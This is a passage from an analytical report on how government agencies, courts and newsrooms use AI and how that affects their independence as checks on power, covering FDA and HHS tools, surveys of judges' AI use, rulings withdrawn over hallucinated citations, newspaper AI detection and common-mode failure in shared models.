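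Some staff reported a more serious fault, which was that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Makary told CNN in July 2025 that he had not heard those specific concerns and that nobody had to use the tool, while the agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models. Invented studies are easier to catch than misrepresented ones, because a reviewer who looks for an invented study finds nothing. To catch a misrepresentation, the reviewer has to read the study, which is the work Elsa was supposed to save.

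Elsa has since moved closer to the agency's main decisions. In December 2025 the FDA introduced AI agents for tasks that include reviewing products before they go on sale, validating reviews and supporting inspections. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, analyse numerical data and run custom agents, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. At the same time the FDA merged more than 40 sources of application data into one platform, called HALO. With earlier versions, staff had to find and enter the relevant material themselves, so they had at least seen what they were asking about. Now they can query the agency's data directly, and the software selects more of the material.

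In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump ordered a move away from Claude, and the FDA switched Elsa to Google's Gemini. In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, Chew and Yang (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, complain that the switch happened fast, under political pressure and with little transparency. A company with an application under review at the time could not easily tell whether the switch had affected how the FDA read it. The FDA evidently could replace the model within months, which counts against the idea that it depended on Anthropic, but the switch did not test whether reviewers could work without any model.

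Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa to make final decisions, but that the FDA is still not open enough about how they do use it. Outsiders therefore have to take the agency's restraint largely on trust.

### Public records and the press

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which journalists rely on heavily, lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency searches for the records, removes duplicates, decides which ones answer the request and blacks out what the law lets it withhold, such as private details and trade secrets. The law requires a response within 20 days, but requesters can wait months. Several agencies have told courts that staff cuts made them miss deadlines.

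In November 2026 HHS described a test of AI in this whole sequence, from search to delivery. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires agencies to use for AI. In one run the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. In another it processed 44,811 pages in less than a day. HHS says that analysts review and approve every suggestion and that the error rate is below 5%. It also says that staff found no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers left exposed in the pages they checked by hand.

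The last result, that no names were exposed, does not show how often the software hides something the public has a right to read, which is what reporters need to know. A system that blacked out every word would also expose no names. HHS gives no separate figure for wrongly hidden text, does not define an error, and does not say how many pages staff checked by hand. The promised complete human review would also take considerable time. If an analyst spent only five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions, the job would take about 26 eight-hour working days. HHS could assign a team to it, but much of the saving would disappear, and a tired analyst would have a reason to approve redactions without checking them properly.

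Other departments are buying similar tools. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one from Google, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's and the Justice Department uses Veritone's, according to Yildirim's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Employees still review the tools' recommendations. But a reporter who asked the Interior Department about its contracts with Microsoft might receive pages that a Microsoft tool had screened first. The reporter would have no way to check whether the tool had favoured Microsoft, though nothing suggests that it would. A freedom-of-information expert at the University of Florida told the Post that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

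Faster release of records could also help journalists, since delay is itself a way of withholding information and a document that arrives two years late is often useless to a newspaper. HHS presents its test as part of a drive for openness, and the same month it launched a website that makes tens of thousands of its records searchable (HHS, 2026). Whether journalists gain overall depends on how many of the pages they get sooner are still readable. They can see a redaction and appeal against it, but they are unlikely to notice a record that the search missed. Ronald Capaldi, whose proposals are summarised in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*, wants audits of these systems and a ban on using the trade-secret exemption to hide how contractors' tools work.

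### Whether a decision would have differed

The public record of agencies' AI use is incomplete. HHS's 2025 AI inventory left out the department's use of Musk's chatbot Grok on a nutrition website, according to DistilINFO, although a separate list of commercial tools included a product from Grok's maker. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025), lawyers who deal with environmental agencies say they struggle to learn why, how and when those agencies use AI. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *HHS FOIA* page records an August 2025 request for documents about HHS's decision to review public comments with AI, and the group has had to appeal.

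Even a complete inventory would not show whether a tool's errors had changed a decision, which is the fact that matters most for independence. Suppose an FDA reviewer asks Elsa to summarise the side effects in a drug trial, reads the summary and recommends approval. The inventory would correctly list a summarising tool, and the agency would correctly state that a person made the decision, even if the summary had omitted three cases of liver damage that would have led the reviewer to demand another trial.

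The FDA could tell these situations apart only by giving the same file to a second reviewer who worked without Elsa, and doing so often enough to separate the tool's effect from ordinary disagreement between experts. It could use old applications, since it already knows which of those drugs later proved harmful. The tests that the British regulators run are useful, but they check only whether a tool's output matches a reference answer. A tool that gets 95% of its answers right might change no decisions or most of the close ones, depending on which answers it gets wrong.

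## AI use by judges, and the rules that limit it

Judges publish their reasons for important rulings, so outsiders can see more of a court's reasoning than of an FDA reviewer's. But opinions rarely mention the tools used to produce them, so researchers mostly have to ask judges how much they use AI.

### What federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Northwestern University survey, which Linna believes is the first to question a random sample of US federal judges about AI. The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle preliminary matters and some smaller cases), district judges (who run most trials) and appeals court judges. They randomly picked about 29% of each group, emailed these 502 judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

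Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work. Only 5.4% used one daily and 17% weekly, so 22.4% used AI regularly. Another 19.6% used it monthly, and the same share rarely. Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. No judge reported using ChatGPT every day.

Among the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, legal research was the most common purpose (30%), ahead of reviewing documents (15.5%). Two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7%) to edit them. Five (4.5%) said they used it to inform decisions and two (1.8%) to make them.

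These figures may understate judges' use of AI. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges said they did not use it in their work, although only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI but also reported using a listed tool, including three who used one every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or use AI so little that they don't count it. Some may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

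The judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their offices than by themselves. Most of these others are law clerks, usually recent graduates who do research and often write first drafts. But several judges did not know what their clerks were doing with AI. One clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI tool's memo were fake.

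Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at nine percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem. Of the 112 who did, 69 had used AI. The share in the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others had used it, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may well have been more willing to reply. Only six appellate judges replied, so the survey is very weak evidence about appellate courts. It also left out state judges, who are the majority of American judges.

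Each federal judge sets the rules for their own chambers. A third of respondents permit AI use by their staff (25.9%) or encourage it (7.4%). Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. The judges' rules are more alike than these categories suggest. One judge who prohibits AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and one who encourages it forbids using it to generate the content of orders and opinions. Many of the judges who commented take roughly the same approach, letting clerks use AI to find and summarise material if they check the results, but requiring them to do the writing themselves.

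Training lags behind use. Court administrators had offered no AI training to 45.5% of respondents, and another 15.7% were not sure whether they had been offered any. About three quarters of the judges who were offered training took it.

### More filings, and longer ones

Judges who would rather avoid AI still have to read filings written with it. One respondent complained that people without lawyers now use AI to produce long pleadings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, which multiplies the work for the judge and clerks. Another expected AI to overburden judges by helping litigious people produce more motions.

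Court records support part of this complaint. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, finds that people without lawyers used to file about 11% of such cases but filed 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Nothing similar had happened in 25 years of records. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, although case counts cannot prove the cause. Some of these people probably have good claims they could not have put into words before, so the increase is not all bad for justice.

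Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints with such signs rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share was also above a third in San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, which notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

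Ordinary AI detectors do badly on legal writing because lawyers share a narrow vocabulary and copy standard passages from one another, which leaves few distinguishing features to detect. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To choose the right settings, they used documents that AI had certainly helped to write, taken from a database of cases in which judges had caught parties citing fictitious decisions. They then counted how many recent complaints resembled those documents more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

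The researchers consider their estimates conservative. One weakness is that all the known AI documents came from people careless enough to be caught. A lawyer who edits a model's draft well may produce a document that resembles neither those nor documents written without AI. The estimates also cannot separate complaints that AI wrote from those it only polished.

There is much less evidence about AI use in judges' own opinions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an informal analysis by Denain that looked for AI-written text in federal court opinions. Any such count faces the same problem with settings, and nobody has a large enough collection of opinions known to be AI-written to fix it. Paraphrasing also makes AI text harder to detect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mentions a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy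 from 70.3% to 4.6%. A judge who put a model's paragraph into their own words would probably escape detection.

The growing volume of filings gives judges a practical reason to adopt AI. A litigant can generate a motion with AI in minutes, and the court still has to rule on it. In *Judges On AI*, Albright, a federal district judge in Texas, argues that AI could do administrative work and organise the material for hearings and opinions, which would leave judges more time for the issues that the parties dispute. Some survey respondents agreed, and a few complained that they had no approved tools to try. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure testing environment that the judiciary would control.

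### Two withdrawn rulings

Two rulings from the summer of 2025 show what can go wrong. On June 30, Julien Xavier Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations, some attributed to the litigants. Neals withdrew the opinion after a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court about the errors.

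Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. The intern had not asked permission or told anyone, and had broken the rules of both the law school and the chambers. Neals had banned generative AI from research and drafting, but had told staff about the ban only orally.

The second ruling came from Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, who on July 20 temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), the order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who had never been parties to the case. It also quoted phrases that do not appear in the law and cited sworn statements from four people who may not exist.

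The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one to the public record. When the state asked for an explanation, he wrote that none was warranted, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges, Wingate (2025) replied in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the case file.

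Both judges said the court had published a draft before the usual review. In Wingate's chambers, that review has several levels and includes citation-checking software. On this account, the reviewers never saw the draft or its errors, and nothing stopped the court from issuing it as an order without review.

The corrected Mississippi order makes that explanation less reassuring. The chambers knew the first version was unreliable and had gone back over it, but the new order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The problem came up at oral argument before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas.

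Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printing rule is a good safeguard against invented cases, because they can't be printed from Westlaw. It does less to catch a real case that the draft misdescribes, unless someone reads the printout. Neals put his ban in writing and added a multi-level review of opinions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The review is probably more useful than the written ban, because his intern had already ignored one ban.

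The Fifth Circuit was harsher than Grassley. On October 22, 2026, it threw out Wingate's order and had the case reassigned to another judge, a step it rarely takes. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job". Wingate had removed the first version of the order from public view, and the panel said it was lucky to be able to read it in a copy that the state's lawyers had attached to a motion. Without that copy, the appeal judges would have had trouble seeing what had gone wrong.

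It is harder to say whether AI changed either result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in August 2025 and again declined to dismiss the suit. This is weak evidence that the errors had not decided the matter, since judges may be reluctant to change a result they have already announced. In the Mississippi appeal, one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

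Lawyers on the losing side caught the first errors in both cases. They could do so because they knew what their clients had said and who was in the lawsuit. Courts rely heavily on this kind of help. One survey respondent, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, reported being unlikely to discover fake citations in a brief unless the opposing lawyer spotted them. People without lawyers, who now bring a growing share of cases, are much less able to provide that check. The lawyers' check also works best on crude errors. If an AI research memo had cited only real cases but omitted the best one for CorMedix, the company's lawyers would have caught the omission only if they knew of the case themselves.

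### What judges may delegate

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. Its "general, non-technical suggestions" allow judges and staff to use AI and experiment with it, but caution them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reported that the courts declined to share the guidance itself. A litigant could therefore hardly use it to hold a judge to account. In practice, the limits on judges come from their chambers' own rules and the appeals courts.

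The senior judiciary of England and Wales published guidance on judges' use of AI in 2023 and has updated it several times. The guidance lists summarising text, preparing presentations and writing emails as potentially suitable tasks for AI. It advises against relying on AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, but they generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including work done with AI. The guidance sets no penalties of its own, so enforcement depends on appeals and the ordinary complaints system.

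Colombia's rules grew out of a January 2023 case in which a judge in Cartagena ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment, and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The Court held that AI may help with tasks like managing documents and correcting or summarising text, but cannot replace the judge's own reasoning about facts and law. Judges who use AI must make clear how they used it and where the results appear. The Court also ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines. A party who suspects that AI decided the case can challenge the ruling as a breach of due process.

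Brazil, whose courts have tens of millions of pending cases, allows more. The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 of 2025 lets judges use generative AI to help draft decisions as long as they review the text and remain fully responsible for it. The resolution bans some uses, such as predicting from someone's personal traits that they will commit a crime. Judges can choose whether to mention AI in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use in drafting so that officials can monitor and audit it. That record is valuable because it doesn't depend on the judge's memory or candour, although the parties to the case don't automatically see it.

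The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that make AI tools. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published judgments, are excluded. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the product so that people can oversee it. Courts that use such a system must assign trained people to supervise it and tell the people affected that it is being used. Suppliers that break the rules face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act's effect on a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot is less clear,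 because the classification depends largely on the purpose the supplier intended.

American courts have been slow to adopt binding rules on AI. In a speech urging the judiciary to adopt formal measures, Grassley said that the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's rulemaking on AI has since stalled over the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI, and that officials are close to shelving its most prominent project. Some of the work would not have limited judges' own use of AI. For example, a draft evidence rule from 2025 concerns machine-generated evidence that the parties bring to court.

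A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include or rely on fabricated legal authority. AI use alone would not be misconduct, so the headline of the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) overstates the bill. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many fabrications there were, whether they affected the outcome, and what checks or training the judge had. The bill would give judges a good reason to verify citations, but it would not cover a judge who signed a model's reasoning without much thought, provided the cases in it were real.

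Rules that leave disclosure to the judge also have the weakness that a judge who discloses AI use may draw criticism that silence would have avoided. Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas and a co-author of the judges' survey, told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to help with parts of an election-law case. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel reviewing one of his election rulings brought up the interview. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which the panel says it is uncertain whether he meant that case, then quotes Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

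### Is writing part of deciding?

Most of these rules assume that a judge can separate the decision from the document that explains it. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, defends people who let AI do their writing, although he does not write with AI himself. He argues that important people have always had staff to write for them, and everyone else has accepted it. If society is going to shame ordinary people for using AI, he writes, "let's shame the relatively powerful for using staff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*). In December 2026 he turned to the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), subtitled "Welcome Judges!"

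The comparison with staff fits judges unusually well because law clerks write the first drafts of many opinions. The judge edits and signs them, and people generally accept the rulings as valid. If a judge may adopt a clerk's words after reading them carefully and agreeing with them, it isn't obvious why the judge may not do the same with a model's.

People who object to judges drafting opinions with AI usually hold that lawyers find out whether an argument works by writing it. *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write* (Mukherjee and Chakrabarty, 2026) asks what happens to law schools' promise to teach first-year students to think like a lawyer when a model does the writing. Judges say "it won't write" about an opinion that seemed right in discussion but doesn't hold up when written down. A judge who receives a fluent draft may never discover this problem, because a language model can make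 almost any result sound reasonable. Nathalie Smuha, whose work Legal Theory Blog presents in *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), adds that good judging takes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. On that view, a more accurate draft would not necessarily make a better judge.

The objection applies to clerks too. One survey respondent worried about missing nuance by editing employees' work instead of doing it alone, and thought AI would make this worse. Lessig's critics must therefore accept either that heavy use of clerks already weakens judging or that clerks differ from AI tools in some way that matters.

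Law clerks and AI models differ in ways that matter for judicial independence. A clerk who has spent two weeks with the file can tell the judge which arguments she left out and why she found a witness unconvincing. A model will also answer such questions, but its answer may sound plausible without describing how it produced the draft. Clerks work for one judge and move on after a year or two, so their mistakes and prejudices stay in a few chambers, while a popular model could bring the same ones to hundreds. The court also employs the clerk, whereas the company behind the model may one day be a party before that court.

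None of this rules out AI drafting for routine orders, where the result is rarely in doubt and a judge can check the text in a minute. In harder cases, whether the judge reaches a decision before seeing a draft probably matters more than who wrote the text. The Cartagena judge survived review because he had made up his mind, and could say why, before he asked ChatGPT. Judges who do the same can compare the draft with their own reasoning and will notice if it argues for a slightly different conclusion. They have no such reference point if they begin with the draft. If an opinion discloses only that AI was used, the parties cannot tell whether the judge decided before or after seeing the draft.

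## AI use in news production

Newspapers publish far more text than courts do, and researchers can run detection software on it to find AI writing that nobody has disclosed. They can also survey journalists about uses that don't show in the published text, such as transcribing interviews.

### What journalists hand to AI

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 56% used AI for work at least once a week, 27% used it less often and 16% had never used it. Language tasks were the most common uses, with 49% using AI in a typical month for transcription or captions, 33% for translation, and 30% for checking grammar or copy-editing. Fewer used it for work that calls for more news judgment: 22% for researching stories, 16% for generating ideas,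 16% for headlines and other parts of articles, 12% for checking facts or sources, and 10% for first drafts.

The survey is two years old and defined AI broadly enough to include simple rule-based automation. Like the American judges, the journalists reported more AI use when shown a list of specific tasks than when asked a general question. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks they used AI for themselves, but eighth among those they had seen AI used for at their main outlet. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists don't feel comfortable telling colleagues they use AI for research. An editor who doesn't know that AI did part of the research has no particular reason to check that part.

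In the survey, frequent users of AI were more likely to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and the journalists happiest with the time they had for complex work did not use AI at all. These results do not support the hope, common among publishers, that AI will take over dull work and leave reporters more time for investigations. However, the survey took place at a single point in time, so it may only show that overworked journalists turn to AI.

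### How much published news AI writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as at least partly AI-written, with 5.2% labelled AI-generated and 3.9% labelled mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human.

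That figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Pangram's maker says it wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, or one in 100,000, but people from the company are among the study's co-authors, so outside checks matter. One independent test found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. Graphite's *Five Percent* reports a much higher rate for web articles in general, with Pangram flagging 1.844% of about 15,700 that predate ChatGPT.

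Even the worst of these rates would not overturn the main finding. If it applied to newspapers and Pangram missed no AI text, the true share would be about 7.4%, and any missed text would raise it. But at that rate nearly one flag in five would be false, making Pangram a poor basis for accusing any particular reporter. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of a sample of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI-generated" ones. Russell and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the two programs treat mixed articles.

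AI use was much more common at small papers. The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged 27.7% of weather articles, 5.2% of articles on crime and justice, and 4.3% of those on war. AI use therefore seems to be most common on subjects where reporters are least likely to confront powerful people. The pattern at small papers is more worrying, because a local paper may be the only one that covers the town council.

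Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human-written. AI may not account for the whole difference, because newspapers that use it to make up for a lack of staff probably also have too few people to check articles.

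In June 2026 the same project added newer articles and rescored the whole collection with a later version of Pangram, but the announcement gives no new overall share (AI News Audit, *Updates*, 2026). *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a smaller study of three Turkish news outlets, used a different detector and estimated that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of articles since 2023. Its estimate for January 2026 was no higher than the one for 2023, which is odd given how fast the technology spread, so the articles it flagged may include false positives.

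Some outlets have gone much further than average in using AI. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site where one person was publishing more than 50 stories a day, which in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes for each story, including any checking. The Daily Beast was more cautious and tried AI on 150-word news summaries, with safeguards, but an error still got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

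At the most prestigious papers, AI text appears mainly in the opinion section. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, against 0.7% of their news articles. Regular columnists hardly used AI, and most of the flagged pieces came from guests, including senators, governors and chief executives. A year later, the news site Semafor used Pangram to check a month of guest columns from the three papers. It found that 10 of the 310 were at least 80% AI and another 40 were partly AI, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). The two sets of figures don't show a trend, because the first also covers staff columnists.

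After the financier Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for a column in The Wall Street Journal, Nieman Lab asked 24 American newspapers about their rules. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that none of the editors who replied would accept an opinion piece written by AI. But a senator's AI-written column matters less for the press's role as a check than AI in the reporting about that senator, because readers already know that the column gives the senator's side.

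### From distribution to production

Technology companies had power over newspapers long before language models. Search engines and social networks influence which stories people see, and a publisher can lose much of its audience when one of them changes its ranking. But search engines rank stories after journalists have finished them.

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 academic and other publications, concludes that AI extends this power into the making of the news. Few companies can afford to develop the most capable models. Newsrooms mostly use what those companies sell, and small outlets have the least bargaining power. In the British survey, 57% of journalists said that their main outlet used only outside suppliers' AI tools, and 9% said that it used only its own. Newsrooms' use of the tools can also generate data that helps the suppliers improve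 their models, which may then compete with the newsrooms for readers. A publisher that relies on the same company for readers, revenue and writing tools will find it harder to challenge that company, and harder still if the company also provides licensing income or grants.

Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what to publish, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. They argue that the first two are gradually passing to models and their suppliers, while journalists remain responsible even for stories they now approve rather than write.

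Sorrentino and colleagues interpret other people's research and acknowledge that another team might have organised it differently. They make a good case that suppliers could influence coverage, but they don't measure how often this has happened. A technology company may also have less power over a newspaper through production than through distribution. An editor can delete any sentence a model writes and can change models without losing readers, whereas a newspaper that left Google's search results would lose many. However, an editor who wants one of the most capable models may only be able to choose between companies that the newspaper has to cover.

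### A false quotation in The New York Times

How much a use of AI weakens the press as a check depends largely on who could notice a mistake. Transcription is fairly safe because, although the software may turn "did" into "didn't", the reporter was there, the recording still exists, and the person quoted can complain. Translation is riskier when nobody in the newsroom speaks the language, though readers who do can compare the translation with the original.

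On April 14, 2026, The New York Times published a false quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The story appeared online and on page A7 of the printed paper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had not checked it against the speech.

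The paper's editors seem to have missed the error too. A reader questioned the quotation on social media the next day, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Unpublished's repost of Michelle Cyca's article in The Walrus. The Times corrected the story on May 1, replacing the invented words with real ones from an April speech, and added a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

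The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the paper then emailed its freelance contributors to remind them of its rules on the material they submit. The response was modest, and oddly directed at freelancers, since the error came from a bureau chief. The Times may have taken other steps internally, but it declined to comment further.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, reacted more severely to a similar failure in February. It took the story down after two days and fired the reporter, who covered AI, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The site already had a written AI policy, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) acknowledges that the story violated it.

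Other outlets have caught mistakes partly by luck. The Mississippi Free Press discovered that it had published an AI-written column by a fake author only when the name on the invoice didn't match (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). But in all of these cases, the published text contained something that someone could show to be false. Poilievre's speech was public, so a sceptical reader could check that it didn't contain the word "turncoats".

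### Ten thousand leaked files

When AI selects what a reporter reads, its mistakes may not put anything false in the story. Suppose a reporter receives 10,000 files from inside a chemical company that she suspects of dumping waste illegally. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. She asks a model to pick out the files about waste disposal, and it returns 300, which she reads in 15 hours. If 40 of the 10,000 files matter to the story, and the model finds 36 of them, it misses four.

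That result is excellent compared with picking 300 files at random, which would have found about one that mattered, on average. A keyword search would have found more than that, but it would have missed files that avoid the obvious words. Without AI, many leaks would realistically produce a much thinner story or none, and AI has already made some investigations possible.

However, the four missing files will tend to be ones that don't look like they are about waste. In one, a manager refers to the dump as "the farm". Another is a scan of handwritten notes, and a third is a haulage invoice that looks irrelevant until someone compares its date with the factory's log. The reporter will also miss things she never thought to ask about, such as an email showing that an inspector warned the company before each visit, which she might have found by chance if she had read the whole folder.

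Suppose the handwritten notes show the chief executive approving the dumping. Without them, the newspaper reports that plant managers broke the law and that it found no evidence that the chief executive was involved. Every quotation is accurate, and a fact-checker who compares each sentence with its source finds nothing wrong, because they also work from the 300 files.

Hardly anyone else is in a position to object. The chief executive, like a bank with a lenient examiner, has no reason to complain. Readers and rival newspapers don't have the files. The person who leaked them might notice, but may not have read them all, and contacting the newspaper again could be dangerous. The notes might come out in a lawsuit years later, or they might never come out.

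The reporter could test the model by reading some of the 9,700 files it rejected. If she reads 300 of them at random, which doubles her reading time, she has about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the missing four. For an even chance, she would have to read about 1,540, which would take 77 hours. If she found no important files in the 300, she still could not statistically rule out nearly a hundred among the 9,700.

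She can learn more with less effort by running a second search with a different method. Suppose the second search finds 30 important files, including 27 that the model also found. It has then found three quarters of the 36 important files the model found. If it found the same share of all the important files, there are about 40 in total, so the model missed about four, and she now has three of those.

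This estimate works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If the second search tool runs on the same model under another name, it may fail on the same handwriting and euphemisms as the first. It might then find 34 files, all already on her list, and she would calculate from them that nothing was missing.

If the files came from the company that makes the model, uploading them to its servers could reveal the leak to the people she was investigating. She would need a model that runs on the newspaper's own computers, or she would have to spend those three months reading.

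## Shared errors when overseers and the overseen use the same models

The reporter's second search falsely reassured her because both tools ran on the same model. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a cause. An aircraft may carry three copies of a vital part so that it can survive losing one, but the extra copies don't help if the same vibration damages all three. A regulator who checks a company's work with the model the company used runs a similar risk. The seriousness of that risk depends on how often the regulator and the company make mistakes on the same cases.

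### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to protect software from failure through redundancy, as they do with hardware. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the answer most of them give. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The method works well only if the programs fail on different inputs, which many engineers assumed they would.

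In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

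Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the failures had been unrelated, there would have been only about 126 such cases.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points line up. More than one student overlooked the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The students' background doesn't explain the shared failures well, since all the ones Knight and Leveson first examined involved programs from both universities.

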